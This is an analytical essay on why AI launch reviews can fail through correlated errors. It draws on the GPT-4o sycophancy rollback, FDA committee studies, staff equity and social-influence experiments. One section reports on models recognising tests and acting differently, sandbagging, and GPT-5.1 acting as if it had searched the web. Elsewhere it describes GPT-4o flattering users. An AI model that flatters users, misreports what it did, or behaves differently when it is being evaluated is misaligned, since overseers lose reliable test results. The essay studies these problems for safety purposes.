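OpenAI knew about the testers' reservations before the launch and gave them too little weight. Correlated signals may still have contributed to that mistake, because how much weight a signal deserves depends partly on whether it adds anything to the others. Three nearly identical measures look much more persuasive to someone who thinks they are separate.

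A more serious version of the objection is that OpenAI cared so much about usage that it would have launched the update anyway. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure of success. After the withdrawal, OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known as GG, although chief executive Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. It seems to have knowingly accepted some flattery to keep those gains, and counting the signals correctly would not have changed that decision. But it withdrew HH after a weekend, which suggests that its leaders had not meant to accept that much flattery.

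There is less evidence for time pressure. OpenAI was under commercial pressure throughout 2025, but neither its own accounts nor the Times investigation mentions a deadline that forced the April decision. The internal "Code Orange" about competition came six months later, in October.

Hindsight bias is harder to rule out, because testers may often say that a new model feels slightly off, and people forget such remarks when the launch goes well. In the example, if testers had reservations about half of all sound updates instead of a fifth, the chance of sycophancy given both their concern and the users' approval would be 15 per cent, not 31. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year but has not published how often testers had similar doubts about the others.

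The accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The employees who described the Slack channel remember a discussion of sycophancy itself. Both accounts could be right if the testers used the word among themselves but not in their formal feedback. The employees also spoke to reporters months later, after users had come to harm, and may have remembered the warning as clearer than it was.

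The messages in that channel could settle this, but they are not public. An investigation might reveal them. According to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026), 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects.

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, though it could have known before the update that it needed one. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, staff had discussed the risk for some time, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. By Altman's account, GG was also too sycophantic, so OpenAI had launched a model with this fault at least once before. This blind spot is therefore much better documented than how strongly the testers warned OpenAI.

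Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, thinks the company should have tested for sycophancy, and asks in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* what such tests would have shown. Later results show that OpenAI could measure it. The blog post *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes the company's figures for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Its main version scored 0.052 on an offline test of sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early tests with real users, sycophancy fell by 69 per cent for free users and 75 per cent for paying ones. A bad score in April would have given the testers a measurement to weigh against the A/B results, but no one knows whether it would have stopped the launch.

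### What OpenAI changed

In its May account, OpenAI promised to add tests to its launch process for sycophancy, which the earlier tests had missed. It also committed to treating problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (making things up) as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. Testers' objections could then stop a launch that users would welcome. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reported a new set of tests for emotional reliance.

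Letting testers block launches can hold back sound updates. In the example, testers have reservations about one sound update in five. The company can block fewer of these by treating a reservation as a reason to investigate further before deciding. A delay of a few days is a small drawback for a product that 500 million people were using each week.

Some of the other measures still depend on users' approval. OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and to let volunteers try some models early and give direct feedback. Volunteers can at least explain what they dislike, so their feedback can be more informative than a thumbs-down. But people who enjoy flattery may stay satisfied with it for a long time. Cheng and colleagues found some reason to worry about this, although they measured people's intentions after one interaction, not their satisfaction over months.

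### When models recognise tests

Adding a missing test helps only if the model behaves in the test as it does in real use. There is no sign that GPT-4o hid its flattery in April 2025, since the testers noticed that something was off. But newer models can often distinguish tests from real use, and if they behave differently in tests, the results can mislead everyone who relies on them.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own behaviour came from tests or from ordinary use. In each category of traditional test, it classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. The tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

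*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models a similar task with 746 transcripts. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The scores depend on the materials. For example, in a separate comparison of six models, all six rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those written by the others.

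A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, and may not change its behaviour in either case. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that recognition and behaviour can diverge substantially. Developers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. GPT-5.2 made such remarks in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of cases in tests of its alignment, compared with 0.018 per cent in real use. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses a similar method on a newer model, notes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

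A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, behave worse because nothing real is at stake, or hide an ability by performing badly on purpose. In each case, the result misleads all its readers in the same direction.

Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that 10 per cent of models would behave dangerously in real use, that safe models always pass, and that each test misses half of the dangerous ones. If the misses are independent, a model that has passed ten tests has about a one in 9,000 chance of being dangerous. But if every test misses the same half, because those models detect tests and behave well during them, the chance is 5.3 per cent after ten passes, the same as after one.

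More realistic tests can help. Williams and colleagues took real conversations, removed the model's last answer and had the new model write a replacement. GPT-5.2 took these for tests about as rarely as it did real conversations. Because the method draws on ordinary use, it can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. It would have caught one in GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. But when the researchers used the method to predict how often GPT-5.4 would do the same, their estimate was 21 times too low, mainly because the simulation differed from real use.

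Tests of the most dangerous behaviour are especially hard to disguise. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use. A model with this information could reasonably suspect a test whenever it gets such a task, and developers have no real conversations of that kind to replay.

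## Financial ties on US drug advisory committees, and what AI lab staff have at stake

Reviewers with sound test results can still make the same mistake if they all gain from the same answer. Staff who assess a model at an AI company usually own shares in the company, and a successful launch tends to raise the value of those shares. Nobody publishes records of how such staff judge new models, but medicine has a close substitute. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts, often academic doctors, to vote on whether a new drug is safe and effective. The votes are public, and members must disclose their financial ties to the companies involved. The FDA considers the committees' advice but makes its own decision.

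### How members with financial ties voted

The health policy researcher Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analysed 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She compared members who had no financial ties with those who had ties to the drug's sponsor (the company that wants to sell it), to its competitors, or to both:

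| Member's financial ties | Odds of voting for the sponsor, relative to members with no ties | p-value | Approximate share of votes for the sponsor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | – | 52% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 56% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 63% |
| Sponsor only, as a member of its advisory board | 4.97 | 0.005 | 84% |

The figures of 63 and 84 per cent come from The New York Times' *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014), which reports that members overall voted for the sponsor 52 per cent of the time. The odds ratios imply that the rate was about the same for members without ties, and about 56 per cent for members with ties to several firms.

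Milbank's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), a press release from the journal's publisher, reports that members who owned a stake in the sponsor alone, or gave paid talks for it alone, were also more likely to vote in the sponsor's favor, while members who received fees from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to.

This suggests that the problem is dependence on a single firm, not contact with industry. A doctor who advises a sponsor and two of its rivals loses less when one firm stops hiring them than a doctor who advises only the sponsor, and a vote for one client may hurt another. But the evidence for this distinction is weaker than it looks in the table. The p-value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.8 for members with ties to several firms. That range includes 1.49, the estimate for members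 with ties only to the sponsor, so the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. The estimate for advisory board members is also imprecise, with an interval from about 1.6 to 15.

A vote for the sponsor may still be correct. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016), another study of FDA committees, points out that members with industry ties may also have more expertise, and tries to estimate each member's skill and bias separately. A company may hire the doctors who know a disease best, or those who already believe in its approach. Both groups might vote for the company's drug more often even if the money changed nobody's mind.

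Other studies have found less evidence of a link between conflicts of interest and votes. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, a team at the consumer group Public Citizen examined 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found only a weak relationship for some conflicts. The team concluded that excluding the members with conflicts would not have changed the outcomes. A study the FDA commissioned in 2009 found no significant relationship. Pham-Kanter attributes the difference to her much larger dataset, which could reveal patterns that smaller ones missed.

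That may be part of the answer, but the definition of a conflict also matters. Cooper and Golec, in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak positive relationship between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition, and a significant negative one under a broader definition. They found stronger evidence that members' characteristics, such as level of expertise, drive their votes. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), a systematic review of eighteen studies, found mixed evidence on members' votes but much clearer evidence on members of the public who speak at the meetings. Speakers with financial ties had between 3.0 and 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony.

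The safest reading is that an ordinary financial tie has little or possibly no effect on average, but a close tie to one company may have a large one. AJMC's *ISPOR panelists ask can the FDA advisory committee process be strengthened* reports that Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Kanter, later grouped ownership stakes with advisory roles when describing the strongest effect. An AI company's employees have a closer tie than either, since they depend on one firm for their salary, shares and often their reputation.

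Financial ties are also far more common at an AI company than on FDA committees, where an average of only 13 per cent of participants had a reported interest. Even a strong bias among those participants would rarely decide a vote. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the US government's audit office, the GAO, notes that federal rules prohibit members from taking part in meetings that could affect their financial interest, unless the FDA grants a waiver. If an AI company applied that rule to its launch reviews, hardly any employees could take part.

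### Voting one after another

Until 2007, FDA committee members voted in turn and explained their reasons aloud, so the last to vote had heard everyone else. The FDA then switched to simultaneous voting, partly because economists had warned of herding, in which later voters follow earlier ones against their own judgement.

Herding is hard to tell from ordinary agreement, because members who have read the same trial data will often vote alike without copying anyone. In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord (2020) used the change in procedure to separate the two. Their data, described in *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees*, contain more than ten thousand votes cast under both systems. They estimate that about half of the members were willing to vote against their own assessment if the earlier votes pointed the other way. But members were seldom in that position, and only 9 per cent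 of the votes cast in turn were herd votes. Temporary members were more prone to herding than permanent ones.

A herding rate of 9 per cent is about one vote per question on a committee of eleven. That would rarely reverse a decision, but it can turn a 10 to 1 result into a unanimous one. An observer who treats unanimity as especially strong evidence would be misled more often than one would expect from the low rate of herding.

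*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a later study of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016, confirms that unanimity became less common after the switch, falling from about 45 per cent of questions to 26 per cent. If nothing else had changed, about four in ten of the earlier unanimous votes would have been split under the new procedure. But the study disputes that herding was the main reason. After 2007, committee members discussed a wider range of topics, spoke for more equal lengths of time and put more of their questions to one another. When the researchers controlled for the range of topics, the estimated effect of the voting procedure fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.

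Their explanation is that people who must vote before hearing the others' votes have more reason to find out beforehand what the others know. This is plausible, but the statistics don't settle it. Members who disagree about a drug will probably raise more topics, so the wider discussion may partly be a result of disagreement rather than its cause. A 2007 law also changed the FDA's conflict-of-interest rules, and several studies suggest that members had fewer conflicts of interest afterwards. That could have affected both the discussions and the votes.

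Smaller studies add to the uncertainty. Saab, in *Sequential Voting, Deliberation, and Conformity*, finds that experts on FDA committees wanted to conform, which could lead them to follow colleagues' votes against their own information. But *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* found that on a panel for heart and circulation devices, members who spoke later were more likely to be in the minority. If members simply copied earlier votes, those voting last should be in the majority more often. The pattern also appeared when the panel voted simultaneously, so the order of discussion may matter even if votes are secret until the end.

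The new procedure seems to have improved the advice, whatever the mechanism. The FDA later withdrew, or added its most serious label warning to, a smaller proportion of the drugs that committees had recommended, even though committees recommended a slightly larger share of drugs than before. An AI company could easily get a similar benefit by asking reviewers to submit written judgements at the same time. That would stop them from following each other's votes, but it wouldn't change how much each reviewer stood to gain or lose from a launch.

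### Why more reviewers with the same stake don't help

A constant stake makes reviewers less likely to judge correctly when a dangerous model would be profitable to launch. If the stake varies from case to case, for example because a deadline is near, it also makes them more likely to err on the same cases.

Suppose that reviewers with no stake judge both dangerous and safe models correctly 70 per cent of the time. The odds that one of them approves a dangerous model are then 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Now give every reviewer a stake that shifts these odds as much as Pham-Kanter's ties to the sponsor did. Multiplying by 1.49 raises the odds to 0.64, which lowers competence on dangerous models from 0.70 to 0.61. Multiplying by 4.97, the figure for advisory board members, lowers it to 0.32. If nothing else correlates the reviewers' errors, a majority rejects this percentage of dangerous models:

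| Reviewers | No stake | Weak stake | Strong stake | Strong stake in half of cases, none in the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70.0 | 61.0 | 32.0 | 51.0 |
| 3 | 78.4 | 66.2 | 24.2 | 51.3 |
| 9 | 90.1 | 75.4 | 12.5 | 51.3 |
| 21 | 97.4 | 84.9 | 4.2 | 50.8 |
| Limit | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

Adding reviewers can compensate for the weak stake, because each is still right more often than wrong, but 21 of them still do worse than nine reviewers with no stake. With the strong stake, each new reviewer makes the panel worse. The company could not discover this problem by checking whether reviewers miss the same dangerous models, because their errors among those models are independent. Their overall record would also look respectable, because the stake that makes them miss dangerous models raises their accuracy on safe ones to 92 per cent. If both kinds are equally common, they are right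 62 per cent of the time.

In the last column, reviewers' competence on dangerous models is 0.70 without a deadline and 0.32 with one, or 0.51 on average. If their errors were independent, a large enough panel would almost always be right. But the deadline affects all the reviewers at once, so a panel of 21 is no better than a single reviewer. If one reviewer misses a danger, the chance that the next also misses it rises from 49 to 56 per cent.

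The odds ratios come from doctors who voted on drugs, and nobody knows whether they are similar for engineers who assess AI models. The example assumes they are. It also leaves out flawed tests and conversations among colleagues, which would make the errors even more correlated.

### What the staff of AI companies own

Anthropic's employees have a very large financial stake in the company. It listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, when it had around 5,300 employees. In *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, Cameron (2026) used the company's filings to value employees' options and other share awards at over $270 billion at the end of the first day of trading. By one outside estimate, nearly every employee became a millionaire on paper, and up to 2,800 had holdings worth more than $10 million. Each of the seven founders Cameron names had over $20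 billion.

A reviewer with $10 million in shares who expects a delayed launch to lower the share price by 5 per cent could lose $500,000 by voting for the delay. Her vote decides the outcome only if the other reviewers are evenly split, which happens about 14 per cent of the time on a panel of nine independent reviewers who are each right 70 per cent of the time. The expected cost of her vote is then about $68,000. It would be lower if the panel only advised an executive who might ignore it. The direct incentive is therefore smaller than her holdings suggest, though few people would call it negligible.

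Selling shares weakens the tie to a single firm. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reported in June that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had already cashed out $14 billion. According to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026), Anthropic's staff could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of the listing, which left most of their holdings exposed to the share price. Staff who plan to sell also have a reason to care about the price at a particular time. A reviewer has more to lose from bad news about a model a month before she can sell than a month afterwards, and so do most of her colleagues.

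Equity can encourage caution as well. If a model caused a disaster, lawsuits and regulation might destroy much of the company's value, and staff who had kept their shares would lose heavily. This gives them a reason to prevent harms that people would trace to their employer, but less reason to prevent harms that fall mainly on others or that they expect a competitor to cause anyway if their own company holds back. Wealth may also make people more independent, since someone who has sold a few million dollars' worth of shares can afford to quit.

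No published study has measured how equity affects judgements of risk at an AI lab. Asking the staff would not be enough, because people are poor judges of what influences them. In a survey described in The New York Times, only 5 per cent of radiation oncologists thought gifts might affect them, but a third thought gifts would affect other radiation oncologists. In another study, 85 per cent of the doctors interviewed said free trips to drug-company events would not change their use of the drugs, but their prescriptions for those drugs nearly tripled afterwards.

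A company could learn more by asking reviewers for private estimates of a danger before and after a large share sale, or by comparing the estimates of reviewers who hold many shares with those of reviewers who hold few. Both comparisons would be confounded, because long-serving employees usually have both more shares and more experience, and models change between sales. The results would still be more informative than staff members' assurances.

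### Exit agreements and legal protection

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause embarrassed him. Within a week, the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the ban on criticism unless the ban was mutual.

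An agreement like this may not change people's private opinions, but it distorts what everyone else can observe. If many former employees think a launch was reckless and nearly all of them stay silent to protect their shares, an outsider may mistake their silence for approval. They all face the same threat, so counting more silent former employees doesn't correct the mistake.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced AI models from retaliating against some employees who report concerns to the authorities or to managers. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could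 contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also give staff a way to report such concerns anonymously inside the company. In May 2025, US senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill intended to protect AI staff nationwide.

SB 53 is most useful to a safety employee who has evidence of a serious danger. It is less clearly useful to an engineer in another department, or to a reviewer who merely thinks the company is too confident in a test. The law also can't prevent financial losses that don't come from retaliation. If a reviewer's accurate warning delays a launch and the share price falls, she and her colleagues lose money.

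### Alarm among people who own shares

Many AI company staff worry about the safety of their own companies' models, so financial interest does not simply determine what people believe. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. The report appeared five days after Anthropic's listing, when Anthropic employees had more money at stake than ever.

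Views that go against a person's interest deserve extra weight, so a decision-maker who knows that a reviewer has a stake in approving a model should give more weight to that reviewer's objections and less to their approvals. In the example above, reviewers with a strong stake object to 32 per cent of dangerous models and 8 per cent of safe ones, so an objection from one of them is about four times as likely if the model is dangerous. For reviewers with no stake, who object to 70 and 30 per cent, the ratio is only 2.3. An approval from a reviewer with a strong stake is only 1.35 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one, compared with 2.3 times for a reviewer without a stake.

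Two dozen worried sources are still weaker evidence than two dozen independent warnings would be. They are a small fraction of the staff, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. They have probably read about the same internal incidents and discussed them with one another. Some told Mills they fear executives will choose profits over safety. They may well be right, but most of them presumably own shares too, and like the oncologists they may find it easier to see the influence of money on others than on themselves.

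Recruitment can also make a company's staff lean towards alarm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei writes that many of the people it hired came because it was known for some responsible practice. Such employees may have been more worried about AI than other experts before they saw any test results. Their shared outlook is a common cause of their judgements and could lead them to overestimate a danger together. Companies also have commercial reasons to describe a model as dangerously powerful, since investors and customers may hear mainly that it is powerful. Adjusting the staff's opinions on the assumption that they always err towards approval therefore won't correct them.

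Amodei's essay also describes a decision that went against Anthropic's competitive interest. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he writes that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. He adds that no incident prompted the delay, and calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

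This is better evidence than a statement of concern, because Anthropic gave up six weeks that it could have used to get ahead. Leaders who cared only about the share price would probably not have done so, unless they expected a reputation for caution to be worth more than the lost time. But Anthropic's leaders made the decision, and it concerned a model that did not yet exist, so it is weak evidence of how a panel of employees would judge a finished model with a launch date and customers waiting. Amodei still regards a general pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, although he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

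## Experiments in which people saw each other's answers

Flawed tests, similar schooling and owning shares in the same company can cause correlated errors among people who never speak. Colleagues also influence one another directly, as members of US drug committees could when they voted one after another. To study this influence, researchers have people answer a question alone, then show them others' answers and let them revise their own. Two well-known experiments of this kind seem to give conflicting results on whether the group benefits.

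### Twelve students in separate cubicles

For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested 144 students at ETH Zurich in groups of twelve. Each student sat in a cubicle and answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006 (198) and how long its border with Italy is (734 kilometres). The students answered each question five times in a row and earned up to 1.40 Swiss francs for each estimate close to the truth.

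Students answered two of the questions without learning anything about the others' answers. For another two, they saw the group's average after each round, and for the remaining two they saw every member's estimates. The influence was mild because students couldn't talk to persuade each other and gained nothing by conforming.

Seeing other people's answers made the students' estimates much more alike but did not significantly reduce the group's error. It also left the truth nearer the edge of the group's range. When twelve estimates are sorted by size, the truth is most central with six on each side, and social information put it about one place further out. The students also became more confident than those who had seen nothing, so someone consulting the group could mistake its agreement and confidence for accuracy.

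The individual students had probably improved, however. For any set of estimates,

(average − truth)² = mean of (estimate − truth)² − mean of (estimate − average)².

The left side is the group's squared error. The first term on the right is the average squared error of its members, and the second is their diversity. If diversity falls and the group's error stays the same, the members' average squared error must fall too. For example, suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 60, 90 and 120, then change their guesses to 82, 90 and 98 after seeing each other's answers. The average guess is 90 both times, so the group's error is unchanged. The members' average squared error drops from 700 to about 143, but all three guesses are now below the truth. Becker (2018) notes that a later reanalysis of the Zurich data confirmed that individual errors had fallen.

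### Networks of forty people

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, ran a larger experiment with 1,360 people recruited online. Participants estimated quantities in pictures, such as the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. They answered once alone, then twice more after seeing the average answer of the people they were connected to.

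The researchers ran 13 trials, each with two networks of forty people. In the even network, everybody had four neighbours. In the centralised one, a randomly chosen person was connected to all the others, who saw only that person's answer. Eight control groups of forty revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. These are the average errors before and after, in standard deviations of people's first answers:

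| Group | Error of the group's average, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Even network | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Centralised, central person pulls towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Centralised, central person pulls away from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| No social information | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The even networks improved in 12 of 13 trials, even though their members' answers became 43 per cent less spread out. The average individual's error also fell, by 23 per cent. The centralised networks didn't reliably improve or get worse overall, because the result depended on where the central person's first answer lay. That person could help without being especially accurate. If the truth is 100 and the group's average is 90, a central guess of 120 is further from the truth than the average but still pulls the group towards it.

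The even networks improved because people with more accurate first answers tended to revise them less. In the model that the researchers used, each person's new answer is

α × own answer + (1 − α) × neighbours' average,

where α is the weight the person gives to their own opinion. Suppose the truth is 100, one person guesses 100 and another guesses 60. If both give their own guess a weight of 0.7, they move to 88 and 72, and the average stays at 80. But if the accurate person uses a weight of 0.9 and the other uses 0.5, they move to 96 and 80, and the average rises to 88. The even networks in which accurate people held their ground more strongly also improved more.

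### Why the results differ

The Zurich groups were also evenly connected, since everyone who received social information saw the same average or the same list of answers, so the shape of the network does not explain the difference. Becker argues that the earlier experiment was too small to detect a modest improvement, and supports this with simulations based on that experiment's data. The Zurich groups that saw averages did become slightly more accurate, though the statistical evidence was mixed.

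Lorenz and colleagues attribute that improvement to how they calculated the averages. A few students made enormous guesses. For Switzerland's population density, which was 184 people per square kilometre, the ordinary average of the first guesses was 2,644 and the median was 130. The researchers therefore judged the groups by the geometric mean, which is less affected by very high numbers. It was 132. But they showed students the ordinary average, which tended to pull low guesses up towards the truth. On other questions, the same pull could have made the group less accurate.

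*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) used a mathematical model to argue that whether influence helps depends on how diverse and accurate the group is at the start. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found support for a similar idea. Groups did better with evenly spread influence when first estimates were fairly symmetrical, but better with concentrated influence when a few estimates were extremely high. This is because wild guesses can badly distort an equally weighted average, and a randomly chosen central person is unlikely to have made one.

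This is a weak argument for giving one person more influence at a company. If most staff estimate that a model speeds up their research 1.2 times but a few say 20 times, taking the median limits the effect of the extreme answers without giving anyone more influence.

The two experiments therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. In both, people's answers converged and individuals became more accurate, while the group's accuracy improved modestly at most. The larger experiment is better evidence about accuracy, but it doesn't contradict the Zurich finding that people become more confident as they converge. That finding matters for a safety review because a decision-maker may treat the reviewers' confidence as further evidence.

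### What happens when reviewers copy a leader

Participants in both experiments gave numerical answers. In 1989, Boland, Proschan and Tong proposed a model of influence for yes-or-no judgements, in which each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise judges alone. The leader doesn't vote and is right with the same probability *p* as everyone else.

Suppose nine reviewers and a senior colleague are each right 70 per cent of the time when judging independently, but each reviewer copies the senior colleague half the time. A reviewer is then right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 when she is right, and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 when she is wrong. Copying leaves each reviewer's overall competence unchanged, at 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.7.

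Their errors are now correlated, though. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, works out by how much. Two reviewers are both right with probability

p × (p + π(1 − p))² + (1 − p) × (p(1 − π))² = p² + π² × p(1 − p).

Subtracting *p*² and dividing by p(1 − p) gives the error correlation:

r = π².

The probability is squared because the leader links two reviewers' votes only when both copy her. With π at one half, the correlation is 0.25, and learning that one reviewer was wrong raises the chance that the next was wrong from 30 to 47.5 per cent. Other copying probabilities give these results, with accuracy in per cent:

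| Probability of copying | Error correlation | Effective votes of nine | Accuracy of nine | Accuracy of an unlimited panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 9.0 | 90.1 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 6.8 | 86.4 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.0 | 74.8 | 70 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.5 | 70.1 | 70 |

Even frequent copying can produce only a small correlation between reviewers' errors. In the earlier example, the panel that shared its test results had an error correlation of 0.128. Reviewers who copied a leader 36 per cent of the time could have the same correlation, so the correlation alone isn't enough to tell whether a panel shared test results or copied a leader.

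The last column changes abruptly at a copying probability of 1 − 1/(2p), or about 0.29 here. Below that point, most reviewers in a very large panel are right even when the leader is wrong, so the panel's accuracy approaches 100 per cent. Above it, most are wrong whenever she is, so the panel is no more accurate than she is. Karge's more general theorem, which allows for unequal competence and more than two options, gives the same threshold in this case. The threshold corresponds to an error correlation of only 0.08. In a panel of nine, accuracy declines gradually as copying increases.

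### When following a leader helps

In 1994 the philosopher David Estlund argued that opinion leaders do not automatically destroy independence, and that deferring to them can make individuals, and therefore the group, more competent. Individuals' judgements can still be independent conditional on the leader's judgement. Whether deference raises competence depends on how good the leader is.

Suppose the senior colleague is right 90 per cent of the time and each of the nine reviewers only 60 per cent. If the reviewers judge alone, their majority is right 73.3 per cent of the time. If each copies her half the time, each is right 75 per cent of the time and their majority 89.2 per cent. It would take about forty independent reviewers at 60 per cent to do as well. But the majority is still slightly less accurate than she is, so the company would get a more accurate answer by asking her directly.

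Deference of this kind works only if people can tell who the better judge is. In Becker, Brackbill and Centola's experiment, accuracy on one kind of question barely predicted accuracy on another, with average correlations of 0.03 to 0.04. Safety reviewers have expertise, so their accuracy is probably more consistent than that of strangers estimating numbers of sweets. It may still not carry over from one subject to another, and colleagues may copy a respected researcher on every subject.

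### How the network spreads a leader's errors

Reviewers may also copy people who have copied a leader. Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, model voters who start with no information and a few leaders who never change their minds, for example three who favour the correct answer and two who favour the wrong one. Each voter repeatedly meets a leader or another voter and adopts or opposes that person's view. After many such meetings, everyone votes.

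In one set of simulations, networks dominated by a few highly connected people produced more strongly correlated votes and less accurate majorities. Networks with mostly local ties kept a higher effective number of votes, and their majorities were more accurate. Social interaction could also make the majority less accurate than it would have been if each voter had listened only to the leaders.

The result describes imitation more than discussion. Voters in the model have no evidence of their own and never hear anyone's reasons, so they can't discover that a leader is mistaken. Real colleagues sometimes can, and how strong their agreement is as evidence depends heavily on whether they do.

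### Sharing evidence or only opinions

Take three reviewers who have each found a different clue about a model. Each clue points to the correct answer 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The reviewers can vote separately, discuss all three clues before voting, or adopt the view of the most senior among them:

| Procedure | Each reviewer right | Majority right | Error correlation |
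| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each votes on her own clue | 70% | 78.4% | 0 |
| They share the clues | 78.4% | 78.4% | 1 |
| Two copy the senior reviewer | 70% | 70% | 1 |

When the three reviewers share their clues, each becomes as accurate as the whole panel, but they all vote the same way. The group does as well as if they had voted separately, and no information is lost even though the votes are no longer independent. When two reviewers instead copy the third, their own clues are lost.

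An outsider sees three identical votes in both cases. If he assumes that the votes are independent and that each voter is right 78.4 per cent of the time, he will calculate a 98 per cent probability that they are right. The correct figure is 78.4 per cent if the voters shared evidence and 70 per cent if they copied.

Discussion can do better than voting when some evidence is much stronger than the rest. Suppose three reviewers each hold one clue, and one clue is right 90 per cent of the time while the other two are right 60 per cent of the time. A majority vote is then right 79.2 per cent of the time. If the reviewers explain their evidence to each other, they can recognise the strong clue, follow it and be right 90 per cent of the time. If they instead follow a senior colleague who holds one of the weak clues, they are right only 60 per cent of the time.

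So a company should not forbid reviewers to talk just to maximise independence. Lorenz and colleagues recommend collecting estimates before people influence one another, while Becker thinks organisations may gain more from managing who communicates with whom than from isolating people. A company can do both by collecting written judgements first, then holding a discussion and a second vote. The first round shows how far people agreed before they talked, and the second may be the better basis for a decision. Recording first answers is also useful in staff surveys, because a private follow-up conversation can clarify the question but can also convey which answer the company expects.

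### Social ties inside one lab

Colleagues at an AI company influence each other in many more ways than the participants in these experiments did. They share offices, read the same messaging channels and hear the same senior researchers speak at meetings. A channel that anyone can post in may work more like a centralised network than an even one if everybody reads the research director's messages and few read a new engineer's. Almaatouq and colleagues note that talkative or persuasive people can gain extra influence even when everyone is equally connected.

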